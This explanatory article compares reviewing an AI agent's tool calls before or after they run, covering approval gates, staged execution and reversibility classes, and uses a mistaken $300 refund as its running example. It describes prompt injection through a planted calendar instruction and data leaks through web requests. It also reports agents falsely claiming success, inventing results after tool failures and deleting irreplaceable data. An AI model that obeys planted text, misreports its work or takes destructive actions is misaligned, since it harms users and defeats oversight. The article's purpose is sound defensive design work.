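# Confirming an AI agent's tool calls before or after they run

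## What it means to confirm a tool call before or after it runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as deleting a file or refunding a customer. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Software called the framework (many researchers call it the harness) receives the request, runs the function and returns the result.

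A reviewer can check a model's tool calls in case the model asks for the wrong thing. The reviewer may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and may check a call before or after it runs. Refusing a call beforehand prevents its effect, meaning the change it would have made outside the model, whereas refusing it afterwards can at best repair that change or stop what would have followed from it. The phrase "human in the loop" fits both arrangements, so a buyer or an engineer can't tell from it whether the review comes before the call runs, which is what they most need to know.

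### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes tool use in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs the matching code and sends back the output, and the model then either answers or asks for another call. The framework, not the model, dispatches each call, which means handing it to the code that carries it out, so a developer can make the framework wait before it does so. For example, one of the guide's sample tools issues refunds for lost orders, and no refund is issued until the framework dispatches the call.

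An agent works by repeating this exchange. One session can run to hundreds of rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents and the files they damage.

For example, a support agent at an online shop might have the tools `get_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. A customer writes that the lamp from a recent order arrived broken. The order held a lamp at $40 and a table at $260. The agent calls `get_order`, and the framework looks up the order and returns the details to the model as text. The model then mistakenly proposes `issue_refund` for $300, the price of the whole order, even though the table was fine. The framework dispatches the call, the payment provider sends the money, and a receipt returns to the model. Based on the receipt, the model proposes `send_email` to tell the customer to expect $300. The framework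 dispatches that call too, and the model reports the case as closed.

In each round, the model proposes a call, the call is dispatched and takes effect, and the result comes back before the model proposes the next one. The timing of a review matters because later rounds build on earlier ones. The refund did go through, so the receipt showed no sign of a problem, and the model carried the mistake into the email.

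A model can put several tool calls into one reply, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. If the refund and the email are in the same reply and the framework holds back only the refund, the customer may read about a refund that hasn't been sent.

### Where a reviewer can stand

A reviewer could catch the $300 at five points on this timeline. For each point, the table shows the state of the world when the reviewer says no, assuming nobody checked earlier.

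| Place of the review | What the reviewer sees | What has already happened | What a "no" can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before dispatch | The proposed call: order number, $300 | The agent has read the order; no money has moved | Prevent the refund |
| After a staged run, before commit | A pending refund in the shop's own books | The pending entry exists; no money has moved | Delete the entry |
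| After the effect, before the result reaches the model | The payment provider's receipt | $300 has left the shop; no email has gone out | Stop the email, try to recover $260 |
| End of the task | The receipt and the sent email | The customer has a written promise of $300 | Try to recover $260, send a correction |
| Later, from a log | A record of every call | The customer may have spent the money; the agent may have made the same mistake on other orders | Try to recover what it can, change the rules for future orders |

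A review before dispatch needs an approval gate, which is code that holds a call until a decision arrives and lets only approved calls through. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, part of the documentation for its agent platform, describes one. When the agent's code calls a tool that the developer has marked, the platform records the tool's name and arguments and pauses before the tool runs. The review comes before that particular call only. Calls from earlier in the same run have already completed, and the pause does not undo them. With a gate on `send_email` alone, a supervisor could stop the email and still lose $300 to an earlier call.

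Staging is the most elaborate of the five. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that stages shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to run programs. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container (a sealed-off environment with its own files), runs the command in the container, and withholds the output from the agent. A second model then reads a short report of what the command did, such as files it changed, credentials it read or connections it tried to open. If this reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output; if the reviewer blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. An allowed command runs only once, which avoids a second run that might turn out differently from the one reviewed.

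YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, stages an agent's changes over a longer stretch of work. It holds the changes back from the real files while the agent keeps working and sees what each command did. The user then reviews the accumulated changes and commits or discards them.

Staging only covers effects that stay inside the copy. Wu and colleagues switch off outbound network access in the container because restoring a snapshot cannot bring back data that has already left. A refund also has effects outside the copy, since the shop cannot copy the customer's bank account. The shop can stage the refund only by writing a pending entry in its own books and contacting the payment provider at commit. The reviewer then sees the amount but not whether the provider will accept it.

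A reviewer can also step in after a tool call takes effect but before the model receives the result. For the refund, a review at this point comes after the money has moved but before the email is sent. Looking up an order with `get_order` changes nothing outside the model, but a reviewer who withholds the result keeps the customer's address from the model, and therefore out of anything it writes afterwards.

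By the end of the task, the reviewer has the most information but the fewest actions left to stop. The agent's closing summary is weak evidence of what happened, so it also matters what the reviewer looks at. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of coding agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These are reports of failures, so the figure doesn't show how agents behave in general, but it suggests that an agent that has done damage often won't mention it.

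*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around models, lists debugging, compliance audits and incident analysis among the uses of logs. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) says that logs describe past events and "do not authorize the next action". It adds that an entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved, or under which policy.

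### The two orderings, and staged execution

In confirm-before-execute, the framework dispatches a call only after a reviewer approves it. In confirm-after-execute, the call runs first and the reviewer then accepts, corrects or reverses the result, perhaps seconds later or perhaps from a log a month later. Staged execution runs a call against a copy or a holding area so that the reviewer can judge the result before it takes effect on the real system. The commit is the step that applies a staged result to the real system and makes it visible to others.

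Under confirm-after-execute, the reviewer sometimes cannot reverse a tool call and can only compensate for it, which means taking a second action that offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state. Charging the customer $260 is compensation. It balances the books again, but the customer has seen the money arrive and leave, and may well be angry.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call these "pre-facto" and "post-facto validation" in *GoEX*, an early design for software that runs a model's actions. They prefer post-facto validation because, they argue, people often find a result easier to judge than a proposal, and they pair it with an undo function. When an action can't be undone, such as an email sent some time ago, they fall back on limiting in advance how much damage the agent could do.

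Zhou and colleagues contrast pre-execution approval with post-execution review, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results "before committing or continuing". In a review before committing, the $300 is still only an entry in the shop's books, but by the time of a review before continuing, it may already be on its way to the customer. The label "post-execution review" alone doesn't show which kind of review a system offers.

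The same review describes escalation triggers, where the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, stops it for a human decision. The trigger determines which calls a person checks. If it fires before dispatch, those calls fall under confirm-before-execute, and the rest run unchecked.

People can also control an agent without making it wait. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the ways people control agents and reports that approval at run time is the only category that pauses the agent until a human decides.

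### What "execute" means for a pull request

Coding agents show how ambiguous the word "execute" is. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes into a project's main version. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that changes code and runs tests in its own temporary development environment. According to GitHub's instructions for assigning tasks, the agent pushes its changes to the pull request and adds the user as a reviewer when it finishes. GitHub also says that another reviewer must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it.

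The reviewer opens the pull request after the agent has made its edits and run its tests, but before the merge. A vendor could therefore accurately describe this product as having review either before execution or after it.

GitHub Actions workflows are automated jobs that a repository runs on incoming changes, and they may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they do not run on the Copilot coding agent's changes until a person clicks a button to approve the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting in March 2026 that lets administrators remove this wait. If they do, the agent's code can run in a job that has access to secrets before anybody has read it, even in a repository where every merge still needs human approval.

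Whether a confirmation comes before or after execution depends on which effect is meant. For the main version of the code, a pull request is staged execution. The edits sit on a separate branch, the merge is the commit step, and rejecting the pull request leaves the main version unchanged. Bindschaedler and colleagues use this case as their running example and treat the merge as the irreversible action that needs guarding. For the tests, the review is confirm-after-execute, because they have already run. That is usually harmless, since they ran in a throwaway environment, but if one of them had written to a live customer database, closing the pull request would not restore the old rows.

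The same confusion can arise with the support agent. "A supervisor confirms every refund" is true of a shop where the supervisor reviews the day's refunds each evening, hours after the money was sent.

### An older vocabulary for the same choice

Engineers were classifying these arrangements long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels for dividing work between an operator and a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale for automation in general. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts on its own. At level seven, it acts and afterwards always informs the human.

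Level five is confirm-before-execute. Level seven is a little weaker than confirm-after-execute, because the human is told about the action but doesn't have to judge it.

Level six causes the most trouble in practice, or is at least the easiest to misdescribe. It resembles approval because the human can look before the action, but silence counts as a yes. Suppose the shop's framework holds each refund for ten minutes and then sends it unless a supervisor objects. This works much like a gate while the supervisor is at the desk, but during lunch the $300 goes out without anyone having seen it. By the definition above, this is not confirm-before-execute, because the framework dispatches a call that no reviewer approved.

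A single line of code can separate the two levels. In a sample from Cloudflare, an approval request that times out raises an error with a message about escalating to a manager, and the task stops, which keeps the program at level five. If the developer had written the timeout so that the task went ahead, the program would be at level six, even though the approval screen would look the same.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation into four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. The support agent could look up orders and work out amounts on its own, but need a person's approval before running `issue_refund`.

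## What each ordering can and cannot prevent

Neither ordering catches every kind of failure. The table compares the two orderings on seven ways a tool call can go wrong.

| Failure | Confirm-before-execute | Confirm-after-execute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recipient or amount | Prevents it, if the reviewer knows the right value | Finds it, but can't make a recipient forget an email |
| Misread request | Prevents it, if the reviewer knows what the user asked for | The user often spots it, sometimes too late to repair it |
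| Instruction planted in a web page or email | Prevents the harmful call, if the call looks out of place | Finds the harmful call after its effect |
| Harmless-looking command with an unforeseen result | Usually misses it | Finds it, if the reviewer inspects what changed |
| Tool that reports false success | Can't help, because there is no report yet | Finds it, if the reviewer checks the real state |
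| Harmful tool output entering the model's context | Can only refuse the source altogether | Prevents it, if the review comes before the model reads the output |
| Later calls built on an early mistake | Helps only if the early call looks wrong | Stops the later calls, if the review comes soon enough |

### Mistakes visible in the proposed call

A reviewer can see a wrong recipient or amount before the call runs, because both are in the call's arguments. That only helps if the reviewer knows the right value. A supervisor who sees a $300 refund on a $300 order may well approve it if they don't know that only a $40 lamp in the order was broken.

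*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer checking calls before they ran could have refused both the renaming and the message. A reviewer checking them afterwards could have ended the wait and restored the account name, but the wrong colleague would already have received the message.

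Misread requests are harder to spot, because the call can look fine by itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples from the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A reviewer has to compare the call with the user's request to catch such mistakes, so Anthropic also gives the model that reviews these calls the user's messages.

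A planted instruction is text that an attacker leaves where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will obey it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) gives the example of a calendar entry for a client meeting whose description includes a "TODO" to email a greeting to a stranger. An agent that looks up the day's meetings may send the email. A reviewer checking calls before they run can refuse it without seeing the calendar, because the user didn't ask for an email. The attack is harder to catch when the attacker's request resembles the user's. If the user had asked the agent to email everyone at the meeting, one extra address would be easy to miss.

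### Failures that appear only once the call has run

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the assistant failed to create a new folder, continued as if it existed, and overwrote all but one of the files by moving them. A news report in the database adds that Gupta had asked for the move, so a reviewer approving each command before it ran would have seen ordinary steps towards what he wanted. Checking the disk after the first command would have shown that the folder was missing before any files were lost.

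Checking a tool call after it runs can be too late. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Staged execution could have helped, since a reviewer would have seen the deletion while the original data still existed.

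A tool can also misreport what it did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response an agent receives from the effect on the server. A server may report success after doing only part of the job. It may also finish the job but fail to reply in time, so the agent tries again. If this happened with a $40 refund, the customer could receive $80.

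In a small simulation, an agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest rate of simulated faults, an agent that retried without checking produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs. When the software checked the real state before allowing a retry, the figure fell to 20%. The simulation had 25 runs per setting and used checks written by hand for each task, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to real services.

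Even when the tool works properly, the agent's account may be false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark. In one, an airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently, the share was 3%. Advani notes that more settings of this kind are needed to establish that the independent check caused the difference. The reviewer also has to check the database, because models that judged success from the conversation did only slightly better than chance.

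How clearly a tool signals failure seems to matter too, though the evidence is mixed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a failed call, agents invented a result, or an excuse for not giving one, 10% to 25% of the time, depending on their instructions. They did so mostly when nothing in the tool's response marked the call as failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), however, models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses even though the failure was visible to them. A plain instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a stricter reporting format reduced it to 0.8%. Marking failed results clearly is probably worthwhile, but it doesn't replace checking the real state. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), that check corrected many false final claims overall but added nothing for a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

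Harmful tool output is the only failure on the list that review after execution is best placed to prevent. When an agent asks to open a web page, a reviewer who checks the call before it runs sees little more than an address. The harmful text arrives only when the call runs, and it has no effect until the model reads it. Anthropic scans files, web pages and other tool outputs before the model reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* goes further by using a model to remove the words that would trigger a tool call.

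### Later calls built on an early mistake

An early mistake can make every later call look reasonable. In the lamp example, the email promising $300 matches the receipt for $300, so a reviewer who sees only those two has no reason to refuse the email.

Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Hard tasks may explain some of that, since agents make many mistakes on them anyway, but the low recovery rate suggests that a reviewer shouldn't count on the agent to correct itself.

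Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence available to the agents contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. These figures are provisional because a language model labelled the runs, and the researchers had not yet checked its labels against independent human ones.

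In the same study, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A reviewer who rejects a result may therefore need to correct the agent's instructions as well as its last action.

### Why neither reviewer has the better position

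Before a tool call runs, a reviewer can only predict its effect, which also depends on facts outside the call, such as whether a folder exists or who reads an inbox. A reviewer after execution doesn't have to guess, but is least able to repair the damage when information has left the system or other people have acted on a result. For example, the recipient of a deleted message may still remember it, and a customer may have made plans based on a price that was later corrected. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety checks, treats review after the task as useful for auditing and learning but unable to prevent harm during the run.

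Reviewing earlier doesn't remove the uncertainty either. The same survey points out that agents that decide as they go have no complete plan to check in advance. Checking each call as it comes up avoids that problem, but the reviewer can't check calls the agent hasn't proposed yet.

### The case for reviewing afterwards

Patil and colleagues, who introduced the term "post-facto validation" for language models, prefer it partly because code is hard to understand. They compare it to baking, where you probably learn more from tasting the cake than from checking the recipe. Someone who can't read a script for sorting photos can still see whether the photos are in the right folders.

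They accept that this doesn't suit every task, and say that for an audit report it might be better to check the process. When an action can't be undone, they let the user decide how much damage to risk. For example, a user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but not want to give the model access to their bank account.

The opening example from Patil and colleagues is difficult for this argument. A user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user can easily see the mistake afterwards, as Patil and colleagues would expect, but by then it may be too late to unsend the email. In that case, the only remaining protection is the limit on damage.

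One limit the GoEX paper suggests is to let the assistant read emails but not send them. That would prevent it from emailing the wrong person, but also from sending the email the user asked for. GoEX itself uses a looser limit. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent access only to that service. If the user asks the agent to send an email, it gets access to the email account and could still email the wrong person.

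Checking the address before sending would have caught the mistake. Patil and colleagues note that people already do this when they write their own emails. They also propose "dry runs", in which a service previews a call's result and the user approves it before the call takes effect. For an email, this would mean approving a draft.

Seeing the outcome of an email tool call tells the user almost nothing new about whether the email is right, because the recipient and the text are already in the call. The user learns much more from seeing the outcome of a script that changes hundreds of files, so the argument for confirming after the run is much stronger there, provided that the user can restore the files.

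### The case for checking first

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) argues for a lightweight automatic check before each action, mainly out of concern about silent failures, where an action takes effect in the wrong place without raising an error. For example, if an agent replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file whose contents have shifted by one line since the agent read it, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and the tool reports success.

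Althoubi argues that later reviews can easily miss damaged lines. A test passes if it doesn't cover them, a reviewing model may overlook them, and a person can't inspect everything a fast agent does. Automatic rollback doesn't help either if it waits for an error message. A check before the call runs can refuse in uncertain cases, and the agent can try again if the refusal is wrong. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own gate, where a mistaken block usually requires one retry.

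Althoubi's verifier is an ordinary program that inspects the text of an action and the local environment, such as the installed programs and the current file. It doesn't check whether the action matches what the user wanted. For shell commands, it checks whether the syntax is valid, the program exists, and the options appear in the program's documentation.

Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs, of which 1,986 were valid and the rest deliberately broken. It caught 95.8% of the broken commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The grammar and program checks caught half of the broken commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the options check, when the verifier had failed to extract a real option from the documentation. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0%. The verifier missed no additional broken commands,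 but the test contained none of that type, so it couldn't show whether the change would let more through. Checking a command took about 2.55 milliseconds once the verifier had stored the program's options.

A command with invalid syntax or a missing program normally produces an error when it runs, so the agent would find out anyway. Checking the command first saves a failed attempt but mostly doesn't prevent hidden damage, so these results are limited evidence about silent failure.

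The experiment on code edits is better evidence. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result known in advance, and then shifted or reindented the files to imitate changes made since the agent had read them. After a shift of one line, edits that used line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of the files. Edits that identified a function by name replaced the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some functions shared a name.

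Edits that quoted the code they were replacing did much better. When the tool required an exact match and rejected edits that matched several places, none landed in the wrong place. Taking the first match instead caused silent errors in 2.0% of cases. Accepting approximate matches caused them in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts.

Althoubi also built a stricter tool, Robust-Apply, which accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it successfully applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the more permissive approximate matching. The added strictness is worthwhile if the agent can reread the file and try again, but less so if a person has to deal with each refusal.

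The errors in both experiments were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. Althoubi also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the verifier, so the study doesn't cover planted instructions.

A check like this needs a rule that a wrong action definitely breaks, and something to compare the action with. Althoubi suggests confirming that a file path exists, that a call's arguments have the right form, or that a staged database change follows the database's rules. These checks would still pass a valid command that has a harmful effect.

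Whether a program can block the $300 refund depends on the design of the tool. The amount is a valid number and doesn't exceed the order total, so a simple check would allow it. If `issue_refund` also required the name of the item, a program could compare the amount with the lamp's $40 price and block the call. The program still couldn't verify that the lamp was broken.

Patil and colleagues disagree with Althoubi less than their conclusions suggest. Patil and colleagues have a person judge whether the result is what they wanted, whereas Althoubi's program checks whether an action can be carried out as written and leaves tests and other reviewers to judge whether it was the right action. They do disagree about how likely someone is to notice a problem by looking at the result. A person is likely to notice photos in the wrong folder, but much less likely to notice twelve damaged lines in a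 long file.

### Two different questions

Before a tool call runs, a reviewer decides whether it should run. Afterwards, the reviewer checks whether it did what it was supposed to do and whether the agent can safely continue from there, so a call can pass one review and fail the other.

If a supervisor approves the correct $40 refund and the payment provider loses it, only a later check will find the problem. If the agent instead requests a $300 refund and the provider sends it, a later check that the money arrived will find nothing wrong. The invoice check by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues has the same limit. It compares the recorded amount with the amount in the agent's own call, so it can confirm that the system carried out the call, but not that the agent asked for the right amount.

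A correct outcome can also hide a bad process. Advani cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that 27–78% of the successes reported on a related benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. A reviewer who looked only at the final database would miss these breaches.

*ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks one condition before running a tool and another on the result before adding it to the system's record of the task. If the result fails, the system tries another tool, but its published procedure has no step for undoing what the first tool did. For example, if the first tool sent a refund but returned a garbled receipt, the second might send the refund again.

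Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced as the default on several plans, also uses checks both before and after calls run. A model reviews riskier calls before they run, and a separate scan examines tool outputs before the agent reads them. Edits inside the user's project skip the model's review because the user can inspect them later through version control. The reviewing model never receives tool outputs, so text planted in them can't sway it directly, but it also can't check them, which is why the agent needs the separate scan.

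## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Claude Code's auto mode can leave the review of project edits until later because the user can get the old files back, and a developer can apply the same test to every tool an agent has. If someone can fully undo a call, the review can wait until after it runs. Otherwise, the review has to come first. The hard part is deciding what counts as undoing, because an undo command can leave something behind or destroy other people's work.

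### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by whether their effects can be reversed or compensated for. An action is reversible if another action can return the world exactly to its earlier state, as deleting a new file undoes its creation. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can lead to a state the user accepts, as when a ticket can be cancelled for a fee. It is irreversible if compensation is impossible or too burdensome, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data. Read-only actions form a separate category because they leave nothing to undo.

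The scheme comes from 1980s database research on sagas. A saga is a long transaction split into smaller steps, each with a compensating step, so that if a later step fails, the system can run the compensating steps in reverse order. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model doesn't remove these limits, because no amount of planning can unsend an email. The developer has to change the tools instead, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

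Compensation can also fail in ways that an action's label doesn't show. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, the total is over budget, and the agent cancels the trip. The hotel refunds the money but the airline doesn't. In another example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did.

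An agent may not know whether a payment went through. If it issues a refund without checking, and the payment never happened, the refund gives money away. An action is therefore compensable in practice only if someone can check whether it took effect.

### The five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) divide actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples come from their own labels and rules.

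| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the model | Run it | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Run it, then notify | Committing a change in Git, a version control system |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that reaches an acceptable state | Ask, or run within a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
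| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, because the call discloses or destroys something for good | Never run without explicit approval | Sending a message to an outsider |

R3 also includes any change to access rights, credentials, availability or physical objects, however easy it looks to reverse.

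R1 matters most for the choice of ordering, since it is the only class that changes something and still runs before anyone looks. It depends on exact restoration, which has three requirements:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The person or account the agent acts for can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
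- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A good log can meet the first requirement but not the others. For example, a log might hold every field of a deleted customer account, but if only the software vendor's support staff can recreate the account, the deletion belongs in R3.

The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. They differ over whether undoing an email includes undoing what the recipient learned. For a customer list sent to the wrong address, it clearly does, and a correction achieves almost nothing. For a meeting reminder with the wrong room number, a correction is usually enough, so R4 is stricter than it needs to be. But a developer who has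 to give one label to a general email tool should choose R4, because the tool could send something like the customer list.

Waghmare and Sufi are less strict about notifications that a call triggers as a side effect. They classify an edit to a shared document by whether the edit itself is recoverable, even if the system also emails people about it. They acknowledge that someone who counts those emails would put the edit in a higher class.

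The classes assume that a call succeeds as requested, so even a correctly labelled tool may need a check on its result.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. If those labels are right, more than half of the tools that change anything make changes that can't be undone, and only about 15% of them are safe to run first and review later.

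The labels are drafts produced with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. The new rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The review wasn't an independent check, so it can't show which set of ratings is right. The R1 results are still a reason for caution, because that label lets a call run unreviewed and it matched the new ratings least often. Sufi reviewed all 31 R1 tools and kept only one in that class, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

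A list of tools also shows little about how often an agent uses each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, requiring confirmation before irreversible actions would delay very little work. However, Claude classified the calls without seeing the customers' wider systems, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files. For an agent that answers customers' emails, the share of irreversible calls would presumably be much higher.

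Waghmare and Sufi also tested the classes on recordings of 2,158 agent runs, all by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the calls their gate would have held for approval with those held by a simple rule that stops every write and allows every read. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find. The attack reached its goal in 47 of these, and in 29 the researchers could tie it to a particular call. Their gate would have held that call in all 29 runs, and the simple rule would have held it in 18.

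Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have stopped for approval 1,904 times, only slightly more than the simple rule's 1,895. Both totals are more than a fifth of all the calls in those runs.

All 11 extra catches involved reading from the web. An agent can leak data just by opening a page, because the address it requests can contain the data. The gate therefore raises a web request to R4 once the agent has read anything in that session, unless the destination is on an approved list. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reading, their gate caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simple rule. The result is a good reason to treat outgoing web requests as possible disclosures, but it provides little evidence that five classes work better than two. The researchers also didn't run any agent with the gate switched on, so they couldn't see what an agent would do after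 a refusal.

### When undo causes damage

Waghmare and Sufi then tried undoing actions on small test files and databases. This usually worked when nothing else had happened in the meantime.

| Agent's action | Way of undoing it | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a file | Put back a saved copy of the whole file | Erased an edit that someone else had made since |
| Commit a change in Git | Move the branch back by one commit | Removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's; in another test, lost the record of an unfinished merge |
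| Create a database table | Delete the table | Erased a row that someone had added; in another test, left an empty table that the database had created for numbering rows |
| Update a database row | Roll back the transaction | Did nothing, because the database had already made the update permanent |

The deleted table shows why comparing the result with the starting state isn't enough. The database looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so the comparison would have passed even though somebody's row was gone.

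Safer methods exist for some of these cases. When the software first checked whether anyone had changed the file since the agent's edit, it left the later work alone and passed the decision to a person. When it merged the versions, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's, provided the two were in different paragraphs. Saved values also made the database update reversible.

The same action can fall into different classes on different machines. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they used, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

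The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and most had only two or four variants, so the results don't show how often undo fails in real use. They do show that an action's class can change over time. A file edit is in R1 while a good copy exists and nobody else has touched the file, but a colleague's edit an hour later can make the same restore harmful, so if a developer relies on R1, the review has to come soon after the action.

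Wrong labels may matter more if users can see them. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. In a study with 37 people, users felt more in control of recovery and trusted the system more than they did with a chat interface, although the agent's results were the same in both. The interface had other new features, so the labels may not explain the difference. But if labels do raise trust, it is important that actions marked as reversible can actually be undone.

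### Why MCP's hints don't settle the matter

An MCP server can attach hints to its tools, and it is tempting to use them instead of sorting the tools by hand. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, describes four:

- The read-only hint marks a tool that changes nothing.
- The destructive hint separates changes that destroy something from changes that only add something.
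- The idempotent hint marks a tool that an agent can safely call again with the same arguments.
- The open-world hint marks a tool that deals with outside systems or people.

If a server leaves the hints out, the standard defaults to the worst case, in which the tool can change things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

The destructive hint is the easiest to misread because its opposite is "additive", not "reversible". Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a server could truthfully mark `send_email` as non-destructive. Deleting a file is destructive even if a perfect backup exists. The hints also describe the tool as a whole, so they stay the same whether the email goes to a colleague or a stranger.

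Waghmare and Sufi measured how much this matters by turning the hints into classes. They put read-only tools in R0 and any other open-world tool in R4. The remaining tools went into R3 if their hints marked them as destructive and R1 if not. No tool could be put in R2, because no hint describes compensation. Of the 481 tools with hints they could compare, 118 got a different class from their draft label. Using the hints would have required approval for 41 tools whose labels didn't require it, and skipped approval for 20 whose labels did. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint but a label of R4. The labels are drafts, so some of these differences may be errors in the labels.

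A hint may also be false. A server can mark a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files, so the standard requires software that uses the hints to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's developer reference, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns against basing any decision about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. The project recommends network controls or isolated environments for anyone who needs a guarantee.

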